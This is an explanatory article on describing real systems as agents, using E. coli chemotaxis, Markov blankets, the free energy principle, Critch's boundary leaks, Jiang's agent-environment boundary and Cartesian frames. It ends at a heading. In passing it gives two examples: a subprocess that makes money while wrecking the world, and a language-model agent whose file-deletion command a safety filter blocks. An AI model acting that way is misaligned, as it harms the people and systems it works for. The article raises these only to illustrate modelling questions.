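# Describing real systems as agents: boundaries, internal parts, successors, subagents and accuracy

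## What it means to study agency descriptively

Economists, biologists and AI researchers use the word "agent", with slightly different meanings, for a system that takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of goals. People, animals and firms are the standard cases, and some trained neural networks may be others. A normative model of agency sets out how an ideal agent ought to reason and choose, while a descriptive model sets out how actual agents work and behave. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in 2023 within agent foundations, the field that looks for a mathematical account of agency, because he saw the aims of the two kinds of work diverging. A researcher doing descriptive work starts with an existing system and asks whether it can be accurately described in terms of goals, beliefs and choices, and if so, which goals and beliefs to attribute to it.

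### What a modeller has to decide about a bacterium

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards certain chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. When its flagella turn counter-clockwise, the cell runs in a nearly straight line. When they turn clockwise, it tumbles and ends up facing a roughly random direction. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, runs last about a second and tumbles about a tenth of a second. The cell tumbles less often if the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, so runs up a gradient last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the source.

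Biochemists know the machinery well, and Shah, Xu and Sourjik (2025) describe it in *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides*. The attractant acts on receptors in the cell's membrane, and the receptors switch off an enzyme called CheA. CheA normally attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, and CheY with phosphate on it acts on the flagellar motor to make the cell tumble. Two other enzymes add and remove methyl groups on the receptors. The methyl groups act as a memory a few seconds long, and changes to them return the pathway's activity to its baseline when the concentration stops changing.

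Biologists readily say that a cell gathers information and makes decisions. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, described this way of talking as the puzzle he started from in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He pointed out that the models biologists actually write down are dynamical systems with some feedback loops, and that nobody has a method for deriving from those equations a goal or a world model (information in the agent that predicts what follows from each action in each state).

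To describe a system as an agent, a modeller has to make choices that the equations leave open. One is the boundary, meaning the variables through which the system and its surroundings influence each other. Outward influence counts as action, and inward influence counts as observation. The boundary could enclose the whole cell, or only the signalling pathway, with the cell's metabolism treated as part of the surroundings. The modeller also has to consider time, because the cell responds to changes in concentration and not to the absolute level. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* traces this property to the receptors' adaptation. A modeller who takes the present concentration as the only observation, and leaves out the receptors' methyl groups, will find the same observation followed by quite different behaviour.

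Describing a system as an agent also involves deciding what its supposed goal is about. Xu and Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes four types of object in a model of an agent: environmental states, observations, internal states and actions. An agent could care about any of these, so the bacterium's supposed goal could be, respectively, a high concentration of sugar outside, stimulated receptors, plenty of energy inside the cell, or long runs for their own sake.

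Experiments can separate some of these. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) recounts how Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* is not attracted to some chemicals it uses heavily as food, but is attracted to some it cannot metabolise. He also found mutants that were no longer attracted to a chemical but could still feed on it. This evidence favours explaining the attraction by the cell's receptors rather than its energy supply, and for decades biologists considered the question settled. Later experimenters, however, saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, which Adler had found unattractive, and found that its movement towards oxygen depends on metabolism. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant abolishes the attraction to it. "It wants sugar" fairly summarises what happens when somebody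 drops a sugar cube into a dish of *E. coli*, but these experiments show where it fails as a general account of the cell.

Describing a trained network as an agent requires the same choices, with less guidance from biology. For a language model that writes and runs programs, the boundary could enclose the network's weights alone, the weights and the text produced so far, or the whole software system that passes results back to the model. An action could be one word or one finished command. The modeller's choices of boundary, variables and standards make up a reference frame, and a verdict about agency is relative to that frame.

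### Policies, utilities, graphs and interventions

A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. The rule may involve chance, as in a cell that only changes its probability of tumbling, and it may depend on the whole history of observations. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent can be described as seeking a high expected value of that number. A goal is, more loosely, whatever the agent's behaviour is directed at, whether or not a utility function can express it.

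Much of the formal work uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. It usually also includes a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state.

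For example, a toy model of a bacterium might have two states, heading up a sugar gradient and heading down it. Running keeps the current heading, and tumbling picks either heading with probability ½. A step of running gives a reward of 1 on the way up and −1 on the way down, a tumble gives 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A cell heading up does best to keep running, which has a value of $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. For a cell heading down, tumbling until it faces up has a value of $V=0.9\,(\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12 V)$, or about 8.2. Running down for one more step before doing the same has a value of $-1+0.9\cdot 8.2$, or about 6.4. The best policy is therefore to run when things improve and tumble when they get worse, which is a crude version of what *E. coli* does. The calculation doesn't depend on what the reward stands for, so the best policy would be the same if the reward stood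 for energy instead of sugar, as long as the two rise and fall together.

In a causal graph, points represent variables and arrows represent direct influences. Each variable has a rule for how it depends on the variables that point to it. For the bacterium, arrows lead from attractant to receptor to CheA to CheY to tumbling. An intervention sets a variable from outside, or changes how it depends on others, to see the effect. Shah and colleagues did both. They fixed cells in a chamber, added thymidine (a building block of DNA) at chosen concentrations, and measured the pathway's activity using fluorescent proteins. The response reached half its maximum at roughly 300 nanomolar. Then they deleted the genes for the cell's four main receptors (Tar, Tsr, Trg and Tap) one at a time. Only the cells without Tap failed to respond to thymidine, which showed that Tap carried the signal. Watching intact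 cells swim would not have revealed this.

### The ideal agent and its four problems

The best-known normative model is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents as a candidate for the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In each cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. It does not know its environment, so it considers every program $q$ that could be generating its percepts and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Short programs, the simple explanations, count for most. It then chooses

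$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum is the total weight of the programs that fit a given course of events, and the rest of the formula maximizes expected reward up to a final cycle $m$. No computer can compute this exactly. AIXI also assumes that its environment is computable. Because AIXI itself is not computable, its hypotheses never include a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

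In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same material as everything else in it. These differences lead to four problems, which Demski and Garrabrant regard as entangled.

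The problem in decision theory is how an agent like Emmy can choose at all. Alexei picks the best input to a function, whereas Emmy's choice is part of the world she is reasoning about. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five. It then gives taking the ten a probability of zero, so calculating the expected value conditional on taking the ten means dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about the results of its actions and takes the five because it can prove that taking the ten would bring it nothing. The proof is valid because any statement of the form "if I take the ten, then…" is true whenever the agent does not take the ten.

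Embedded world-models are models of the world that must fit inside an agent smaller than the world. The agent's hypotheses therefore don't include the true world, and several guarantees of Bayesian learning no longer hold. Robust delegation concerns an agent and its successor, which may be its own later self, perhaps after self-improvement, or another agent that it builds, trains or appoints. The agent needs the successor to serve its goals, even though the successor may be much more intelligent. Subsystem alignment is a problem because agents have parts, which may work against the agent's goals. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might set up a subprocess to make money, and the subprocess might find plans that make money but wreck the world.

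### MacDermott's five questions

An agent, or its creator, faces these difficulties when pursuing a goal. MacDermott turned them into difficulties for a modeller trying to think of a physical system as an agent, and added one more.

| Problem in *Embedded Agency* | MacDermott's name for the descriptive question | What the modeller asks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | I/O Channels | Where do actions and observations begin, in a description of the world that contains neither? |
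| Embedded world-models | Internal Components | What parts does an agent have, and how do they work mathematically? |
| Robust delegation | Future Agents | How far do goals reach the agent's later self and its successors? |
| Subsystem alignment | Subagents and Superagents | When do agents contain agents or combine into one, and how are their goals related? |
| None | Identifying Agents, later Agents in Practice | Which parts of the world contain agents, and how well do models of agency fit them? |

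Normative and descriptive questions about agency correspond only loosely. Whether an agent should weigh the causal effects of its choice or the evidence that the choice provides is mostly a normative dispute, so someone modelling a bacterium can ignore it. But they must define the cell's actions, which a designer of ideal agents can often take as given. Both must decide which parts of the world belong to one agent.

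The question about agents in practice has no normative counterpart, because an ideal does not have to match any real system. It covers whether anyone can find the agents in part of the world and identify their components, how close real agents come to the ideal, and whether models of agency will turn out as accurate as those of physics or serve only as a rough guide, like those of economics. MacDermott offered the whole division as a framing. He was not convinced that it reflects real distinctions in the subject, and he asked readers whether it was misguided. When he sorted existing research by it, several projects fell under two or three questions at once. He had hoped to write a full review of the field on this plan, but he found it too hard and published his summaries as they stood.

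### Which kind of work should come first

Wentworth has argued that a researcher who begins with principles for ideal agents will miss things, such as modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact little. He suspects that evolved and trained systems are modular because selection tends to find broad optima, solutions that still work after small changes. A narrow optimum is just as good for an ideal agent, so no principle of ideal choice would predict modularity. (Results about what selection produces are called selection theorems.) He also thinks that starting from ideals makes it easy to skip questions such as what a goal is. He saw no key principle that a researcher who starts with description would miss. He offered this only as his impression of the literature.

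According to MacDermott, the most ambitious aim is to take a description that doesn't mention agents, such as a network's weights or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and identify any goals and world model in the system it describes. Doing this for an AI system would let people check whether its goals were the intended ones, and perhaps change them. A more modest aim, which he attributes to shard theory (an informal account of how training forms goals), is to understand enough to guide which goals emerge.

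The ambitious version assumes that there are definite goals to find. A sceptic can answer that "agent" is only a convenient way of thinking about a complicated object, that many different sets of wants would fit *E. coli* about equally well, and that nothing in the cell determines which set is right. Wentworth replies with an analogy to fluids. Water can be described by the average density and momentum in each small region, and those averages are enough to predict the same averages a moment later. If one adds other statistics about the particles or leaves out some regions, the description is no longer self-contained. He expects "a human who wants things" to be a privileged level of description in the same way. Physicists have the equations for fluids, but the claim about agents is still a conjecture, and any hope of inferring goals from a physical description depends on it.

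One argument for studying ideal agents is that they are simpler than real ones. AIXI can be defined in one line, while *E. coli* has some 4,400 genes. MacDermott accepts that it is reasonable to expect the ideal to be much easier to understand than agency in practice, and to provide most of the insight. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, added that very powerful AI may resemble an ideal agent more than it resembles a bacterium. Wentworth agreed that real agents approach the ideal as a limit, but denied that anyone can find the right ideal without looking at real agents. He cited financial markets as evidence. A family of results called coherence theorems implies that a system should behave as if it maximised expected utility if nobody can drain it of money through trades. Nobody can drain an ideal market, yet it generally has no utility function, because the trades it will accept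 depend on how wealth moved among the traders beforehand. The theorems don't cover this case because they implicitly assume that such history does not matter.

The market example is strong evidence that observation can correct a theory of ideal agents, but weaker evidence that observation should come first, since without the theorems there would have been nothing to correct. Existing agents may also lack the properties that matter most in future ones. No bacterium or market deliberately redesigns itself, and Wentworth granted that a theory drawn only from such systems would probably be incomplete.

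Researchers have also continued to study idealised agents. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts. They proved that for some sequences of actions its predictor fails to learn an environment that echoes each action back, but they could not determine whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developed agents that treat their own behaviour as part of the universe they are uncertain about. Such an agent can have reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal is the rational choice in classical game theory. The paper also proposes these agents as a theoretical model of current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which likewise predict actions and percepts together. Proofs about idealised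 learners cannot test this proposal, because it is a descriptive claim about real systems.

MacDermott doubted that understanding agents in general is just a harder version of building one. He observed that writing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how some arbitrary program plays, and that someone could attempt the summary without knowing the rules of chess.

### A working picture with five parts

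Descriptive work still needs some idea of what to look for. The research group Dovetail, on its page *Agent*, lists a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning or search, that chooses actions based on the values and the model. Its argument starts from a system that would push the world towards the same outcomes in a wide variety of environments. Such a system must be able to affect its environment and learn about it. Actions that succeed in one environment would backfire in another, so the system must also use what it has learned to tell which environment it is in, and Dovetail concludes that it has some kind of model. This last step is the weakest, because a vast table listing the right action for every possible history would achieve the same outcomes with no separate model inside it.

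Dovetail does not expect an agent to have a sharp boundary or a world model that is cleanly separate from its planning. The group suggests defining an ideal type and then asking how far a given system is from it, which makes agency a matter of degree.

*E. coli* is far from a clear example of an agent. It has a membrane for a boundary, receptors for input and flagella for output. Its nearest thing to a world model is the methylation of its receptors, which records the last few seconds but doesn't predict what a tumble would bring. Its choosing mechanism is the level of phosphorylated CheY. The known pathway contains no ranking of outcomes that could count as values. The cell prefers aspartate because aspartate lowers CheY's phosphorylation, and phosphorylated CheY causes tumbles. If either effect were reversed, the cell would swim away from its food.

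## Drawing the boundary between a system and its surroundings

Researchers have tried to define boundaries in terms of information, so that the same definition applies to any system whose variables can be measured. They do so because a firm or a running computer program has nothing like the membrane of *E. coli*, which is an obvious first guess at the cell's boundary, and because even a membrane lets in some influences that its receptors do not register.

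### Markov blankets

Most of these definitions build on the Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of random variables. Let $Z$ be the variables inside a system, $S$ the variables outside it, and $B$ a third set. $B$ is a Markov blanket of $Z$ if

$$p(s,z\mid b)=p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b).$$

If you already know $B$, observing the outside then gives you no further information about the inside, and vice versa. Some authors use the term only for the smallest set with this property.

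In a causal graph, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. In the chain from attractant to receptor to CheA to CheY to tumbling, the blanket of CheA is the receptor and CheY. Someone who knows the state of both cannot predict CheA any better by measuring the attractant. The blanket has to include the other causes of an effect because they are alternative explanations for it. If rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn, someone who finds the lawn wet can still learn about the rain by checking the sprinkler.

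### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to define the boundary between a thing and its environment. His free energy principle began as a theory of the brain and later became a claim about any system that stays distinct from its surroundings. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, reconstruct the original argument, which starts with a system that changes according to fixed laws plus random noise. The system has a steady state, a distribution $p^*$ that gives the long-run probability of finding it in each condition. Its variables fall into four groups: external ($\psi$), sensory ($s$), active ($a$) and internal ($\lambda$). External variables do not directly affect active or internal ones, and internal variables do not directly affect external or sensory ones. The sensory and active variables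 together form the blanket.

Friston then treats each internal state as encoding a probability distribution $q(\psi\mid\lambda)$ over the external state, much as the position of a needle on a gauge encodes an estimate of pressure. The free energy is

$$F(s,a,\lambda)=-\ln p^*(s,a,\lambda)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\psi\mid\lambda)\,\|\,p^*(\psi\mid s,a,\lambda)\big].$$

The first term is large when the system is in a condition it rarely occupies. The second measures how far the encoded distribution is from the correct one, and is zero when they match. Friston argues that the equations of motion for the internal and active variables can be rewritten in terms of the slope of $F$. The internal variables would then behave as if they were inferring what is outside, and the active variables as if they were keeping the system in its usual conditions. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*,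 calls this a descriptive equivalence, an "as-if" version of the ordinary physics.

Biehl and colleagues show that the argument for attributing beliefs to a system on the basis of a blanket alone does not hold in general. They give a counterexample to the step that rewrites the motion in terms of free energy. They also point out that even where the slope of the second term is zero, the term itself need not be, so the encoded distribution can remain incorrect. Letting $q$ depend on the sensory and active variables as well would rescue the step, but only trivially, because one could then define $q$ to be the correct distribution. Their critique does not apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, and they do not claim to have ruled out the general idea.

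They also found two different definitions of a blanket in this literature. One requires that inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, and the other requires that they be independent in the steady state, given the blanket's present condition. Neither implies the other. Suppose a thermometer measures a slowly changing outdoor temperature every minute, with a slightly different error each time, and a notebook indoors holds the previous minute's reading. The weather affects the notebook only through the thermometer, which satisfies the first definition. But someone who knows the current reading can still learn about the weather from the notebook, because it holds a second reading with a different error, so the second definition fails. Any system with a memory of past observations is liable to fail the steady-state definition for the same reason, including a bacterium that stores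 its memory in methyl groups on its receptors.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) tests the principle's requirements in some of the simplest systems available, linear ones with noise and weak coupling, and finds that the requirements hold only in a narrow range of cases. One reply, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022), accepts that the critique found an ambiguity in the equations but argues that it misreads the free energy and its minima. Another, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022), calls the critique's derivations largely correct but conjectures that the principle regains its explanatory power if it is stated for whole histories instead of momentary states.

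Histories solve the thermometer problem because, given every reading the thermometer has taken, the notebook adds no information about the weather. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, define blankets over histories for this reason, and say that steady-state blankets are rarely found even in systems where no direct influence crosses the boundary. Using histories repairs the definition of separation, but a modeller still needs other evidence that the inside encodes accurate beliefs about the outside.

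### Critch's boundaries and the measurement of leaks

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wanted a definition that would tolerate imperfect boundaries and not assume that organisms minimise anything. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he splits the state of the world at each moment $t$ into four parts: the inside $V_t$ (the "viscera"), the active boundary $A_t$, the passive boundary $P_t$ and the environment $E_t$. The inside mainly controls the active boundary, which serves as its actions, and the environment mainly controls the passive boundary, which serves as the inside's observations. A decision rule gives probabilities for the next $V$ and $A$ based on the present $V$, $A$ and $P$, without using $E$.

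Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the inward leak, or infiltration, as

$$\mathrm{Infil}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big).$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, the number of bits the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what $V$, $A$ and $P$ already provide. "Agg" stands for an average or a maximum over time. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak of information outwards, from the inside to the passive boundary and the environment.

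For example, suppose the boundary is a single bit $B$ and the environment is a single bit $E$, both independent fair coin flips. The next inside state copies $B$ with probability 0.9 and $E$ with probability 0.1. It therefore differs from $B$ with probability 0.05, which leaves someone who knows only $B$ with 0.286 bits of uncertainty about it. Someone who also knows $E$ has no uncertainty when the two bits agree and 0.469 bits when they disagree, or 0.234 on average. The difference, about 0.05 bits, is the leak. Knowing $B$ alone gives $1-0.286$, or about 0.71 bits, of information about the next inside state.

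The leak also limits how well any decision rule can describe the system. The best rule that sees only $B$ says that the inside will match $B$ with probability 0.95. The true probability is 1 when $E$ agrees with $B$ and 0.9 when it doesn't. One of the error measures that Critch suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity as the second term of the free energy, and here it comes to 0.074 bits in the first case and 0.030 in the second. The average is 0.052, exactly the leak, and no rule that ignores $E$ can do better. As the chance of copying $E$ rises, so does the error:

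| Chance of copying the environment | Leak (smallest possible error of the rule) | Information from the boundary | How often the guess "same as $B$" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 bits | 0.71 bits | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 bits | 0.19 bits | 25% |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

The size of the leak depends on how the environment behaves. If $E$ takes the value 1 only once in a hundred steps, the leak in the example drops from 0.052 to about 0.004 bits, although the mechanism is the same. A modeller who only observes the system while $E$ is rarely 1 may therefore miss a coupling that an intervention on $E$ would reveal.

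For *E. coli*, a modeller might treat the receptors as the passive boundary, the flagella as the active boundary and the signalling proteins as the inside. Oxygen would then be a leak to the extent that it affects the cell's movement by changing its metabolism rather than by acting on the listed receptors. The modeller could remove the leak by adding metabolic variables to the passive boundary, but this would make the list of observations longer.

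Critch's full definition of a living system also requires the decision rule to produce behaviour that perpetuates both the boundary and the rule. He prefers this to Friston's account partly because he thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything. Self-perpetuation doesn't require a sealed boundary, though. When two paramecia open up to exchange DNA, the leak is large for a while, but Critch doesn't count it as a violation if each cell opens according to its own decision rule.

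Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, liked the proposal but objected to its division into active and passive parts. (Critch's scheme resembles Garrabrant's own Cartesian frames, which divide the ways the world could be between an agent's options and its environment's.) Critch replied that one could calculate how far the inside and the environment each control a feature and assign it accordingly. Garrabrant answered that some features would still seem to be controlled by both or neither. Receptor activity in *E. coli*, for example, depends both on the attractant outside and on the methyl groups that the cell's own enzymes add. A calculation could assign it to one side, but that label would leave out the other side's influence.

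### Whether the blanket is in the model or in the world

Philosophers critical of the free energy principle raise a more basic objection. They say its proponents confuse models with the systems they describe. In Pearl's work, a Markov blanket is a property of a graph that a modeller has drawn, but writers on the free energy principle often treat it as a physical boundary with powers of its own. The blanket changes when the graph does. If a modeller leaves the receptors out of the chemotaxis graph and draws an arrow directly from attractant to CheA, the attractant becomes part of CheA's blanket even though the cell hasn't changed.

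Beck and Ramstead largely grant this. They say that a blanket indicates a possible way of dividing a system in two "and nothing else", and that there are far too many blankets for each to mark an object, since even every small patch of a fluid has one. To choose among them, they add a principle of parsimony, which selects the division that gives the simplest accurate description of the whole system. They claim no metaphysical significance for the resulting objects, only that the labels help with prediction and compression. That is a reasonable standard for descriptive work, but it means that finding a blanket is not enough to justify a boundary, which must also be useful for prediction.

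### Finding boundaries that move

A boundary made of fixed variables cannot follow a swimming cell. The cell may tumble and leave in either of two directions, so if the variables describe fixed places in a dish, no single set of them encloses it in both cases. A flame is even harder to enclose, because it keeps moving into new fuel and no piece of matter belongs to it for long.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm gives every measured element a label (inside, boundary or outside) that can change over time. They assume that three small sets of hidden variables drive the measurements, one set for each label, and that the inside and outside sets don't directly influence each other. An element's label also cannot switch straight from inside to outside. The algorithm cycles through estimating the labels, the hidden variables and the laws that govern them. They ran it at least ten times on each dataset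 and kept the run that scored best on a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity.

In a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which swinging balls knock each other into motion, an earlier method based on fixed blankets always picked an object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment, with balls briefly joining the boundary at each collision. Its second most common answer made the resting balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. People also see the toy in both ways, so neither answer is absurd, but the data did not determine where the boundary lies.

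In simulations of burning fuses, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. Some runs labelled the burnt fuse as the object instead, but these scored worse. In a simulation where particles gather into something like a cell, the algorithm distinguished the initial disorder from a membrane and a nucleus, and identified an earlier and a later form of each. These results show that software can now track a boundary as an object moves and its material changes. However, the tested version assumes that the hidden variables have linear dynamics, and none of the test systems was an animal, a firm or a trained network.

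Possati later extended the method by adding requirements about what an object is for, such as those a designer might set for a cup, and penalising any boundary that fails them. When the data are inconclusive, these requirements largely determine which boundary the algorithm finds. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) applies blankets to a related problem, detecting when the causal structure of a system changes, and reports success on synthetic data and on records from the monitoring of IT systems. Its experiments covered only linear relations and two or three regimes, and the moments of change were hard to assign. The available tools are therefore most reliable on simple systems, and even there the result can depend on the modeller's purposes when the data don't settle it.

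### What changes when the boundary moves

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the designer normally fixes the boundary and doesn't reconsider it. Jiang (2019) showed in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that several of the field's basic quantities depend on that choice. His example is a program that plays video games. A preprocessing step shrinks the screen image before a neural network receives it, and one can count that step as part of the agent or part of the environment. One could equally count the network's first layers as part of the environment and only the later layers as the agent.

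Suppose two screens appear equally often, one always worth a reward of 1 and the other 0, and they look identical after shrinking. A network that predicts 0.5 for both behaves the same however we describe it, but its accuracy depends on what we count as the observation. If the observation is the full screen, every prediction is wrong. If it is the shrunken image, the two screens are a single situation with an average reward of 0.5, so the network is exactly right.

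The optimal policy can also change with the boundary. Computer games produce chance events with a pseudorandom number generator, whose internal state fixes everything it will output. If the agent's observations include that state, nothing in the game is random. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for calling a simulated coin correctly, the optimal policy is then to name the side the generator is about to produce, which gets the reward every time. Without access to the generator, no policy averages more than ½. The policy "always call heads" averages ½ wherever the boundary is. Jiang proves that, in general, the expected return of a fixed policy from the normal starting conditions does not depend on the boundary, because one can measure it by running the policy and averaging the returns.

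Confusing two boundaries can cause serious errors. Jiang constructs a game that ends in one of two states, each with its own winning move. Good early play makes one of the states more likely. An expert that can tell the states apart always wins, so it has no reason to play well early on. A learner that can't tell them apart can improve its chances only through early play, so the expert's demonstrations teach it nothing useful. Anyone judging how close a system comes to optimal behaviour must therefore first say what the system could observe.

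### The boundary of a language-model agent

A language model's weights are the numbers fixed by training. Given a text, they determine a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and separate software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a language-model agent, this process repeats many times inside a program that stores notes, runs commands and feeds the results back as more text. The table compares the three boundaries already mentioned for such an agent, with its stored notes added to the second.

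| What is inside | Observations | Actions | What changes inside during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | The whole text so far, including the model's own earlier output | Probabilities for the next token | Nothing |
| The weights, the text so far and the stored notes | New messages and results from tools | Finished messages and commands | The text and the notes |
| The whole program, with its tools and filters | What users, websites and other computers send | Messages delivered and commands carried out | The text, the notes and the program's own records |

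If the boundary surrounds only the weights, the agent observes the prompt (the instructions at the start of the text). The same weights negotiating for a buyer in one conversation and for a seller in another are then one agent responding to two observations. If the boundary also includes the prompt, the two conversations involve two agents with different starting states and perhaps different goals. People who disagree about whether "the model" favours buyers may be drawing the boundary in different places.

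The boundary also affects what counts as an action. Suppose the model writes a command to delete a file and a safety filter in the program blocks it. If the boundary is at the weights or at the text, the agent tried to delete the file and its environment stopped it. If the boundary is around the whole program, no attempt reached the environment. Someone studying the model's tendencies needs the narrower boundary, while someone estimating the risk to the file needs the wider one.

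Jiang's results apply directly here. If a fixed program completes 60 out of 100 tasks, it completes 60 wherever the modeller draws the boundary. Whether 60 is close to the best possible does depend on the boundary, because a program that can search a database has options that the weights lack when the database's contents are not in the text they receive. A low score may mean that the weights used their information poorly or that the program never supplied the information they needed, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

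An agent's stored notes are the hardest part to place inside or outside the boundary. The philosophical paper *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that a mind's boundaries are nested and sometimes include objects in the environment, and an agent's notes file could be one such object. The notes behave like part of the agent's inside if only the agent can write to the file. But if another program can edit them without going through the agent's listed inputs, those edits are infiltration, and a decision rule that omits them will mispredict what the agent does next. With software, a modeller can test for infiltration directly by restoring a saved state of the agent, replaying the same inputs and random numbers, changing something outside the proposed boundary, and checking whether the agent's next state differs.

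## Saying what the system could have done

To describe a system as an agent, a modeller has to add options that the system didn't take and say what would have followed from them. A complete physical description of what the system did contains only one course of events. If someone restores a saved copy of a software agent and replays the same inputs and random numbers, the agent does the same thing every time. But saying that a chess program blundered means that it could have played a better move, and the toy model of *E. coli* compared running with tumbling, although a real cell does only one at a time.

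Chance in the laws of physics is not enough to justify saying that a system could have acted differently. A radioactive atom might have decayed a minute earlier than it did, but nobody thinks it had the option.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a notation for options. As Garrabrant (2020) explains in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a frame consists of a set $A$ of ways the agent could be, a set $E$ of ways the environment could be, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair:

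$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W.$$

A world can be a whole history, described in as much detail as the modeller wants. A member of $A$ can be a single act or a complete policy, such as carrying an umbrella only when it rains. The frame does not include utilities or the option the agent actually takes.

Suppose Alice and Bob are deciding whether to order pizza or cook, and the restaurant may be open or closed. If they try to order and it is closed, they cook instead.

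| | Restaurant open | Restaurant closed |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Pizza | Home |
| Cook | Home | Home |

An agent can ensure a property of the world if some row of the table contains only worlds with that property. It can prevent the property if some row contains no such worlds, and it controls the property if it can do both. The bottom row contains only meals at home, so Alice and Bob can ensure a meal at home and prevent pizza. But they can't ensure pizza or prevent a meal at home, because neither row contains only pizza, so they control neither property.

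This is a demanding notion of control. In the slides *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), an agent that controls whether it carries an umbrella no longer controls anything once the modeller adds an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Removing an environment can give an agent control. If the modeller assumes that the restaurant is open, the second column disappears, and Alice and Bob control what they eat.

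Observation is the ability to make a choice depend on something. Formally, an agent can observe a property $S$ if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it has an option that leads to the same world as $a_0$ whenever the result has property $S$, and to the same world as $a_1$ whenever it doesn't. To ask whether Alice and Bob can observe that the restaurant is open, we need worlds that record this, so suppose each world records both the restaurant's state and the couple's decision. All four entries in the table then differ. The couple can't observe whether the restaurant is open, because the table has no row for "order if it's open, otherwise cook". If they can check the opening hours first, the table gains that row and one for "cook if it's open, otherwise order", so they can observe whether it is open.

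It follows that no agent can observe what it controls. Suppose an agent can observe $S$, and that in some environment $a_0$ leads to a world without $S$ while $a_1$ leads to a world with it. The agent must then have an option that leads to the same world as $a_0$ if the result has $S$, and the same world as $a_1$ if it doesn't. In that environment, if the option led to a world with $S$, it would be the world $a_0$ leads to, which lacks $S$. If it led to a world without $S$, it would be the world $a_1$ leads to, which has $S$. Both cases are contradictory, so an agent that can observe $S$ can never affect whether $S$ holds, whereas an agent that controls $S$ always can.

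Many properties are neither observable nor controllable. If neither the attractant nor the cell alone determines receptor activity in *E. coli*, that activity is an example, and it supports Garrabrant's doubts about classifying every part of a boundary as either active or passive.

The verdicts also depend on when the modeller starts counting the options. In an example in *Category-theory-first approaches*, Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe chooses the second and Yosef chooses the third. If the modeller counts from the start, Yosef cannot observe Zoe's digit, because he would have to be able to make his first digit depend on it. If the modeller starts after the first move and treats that move as part of the environment, Yosef can observe Zoe's digit but no longer controls his own first one. Garrabrant proves that moving the start later in this way never lets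 an agent control more or observe less.

### Alice without Bob

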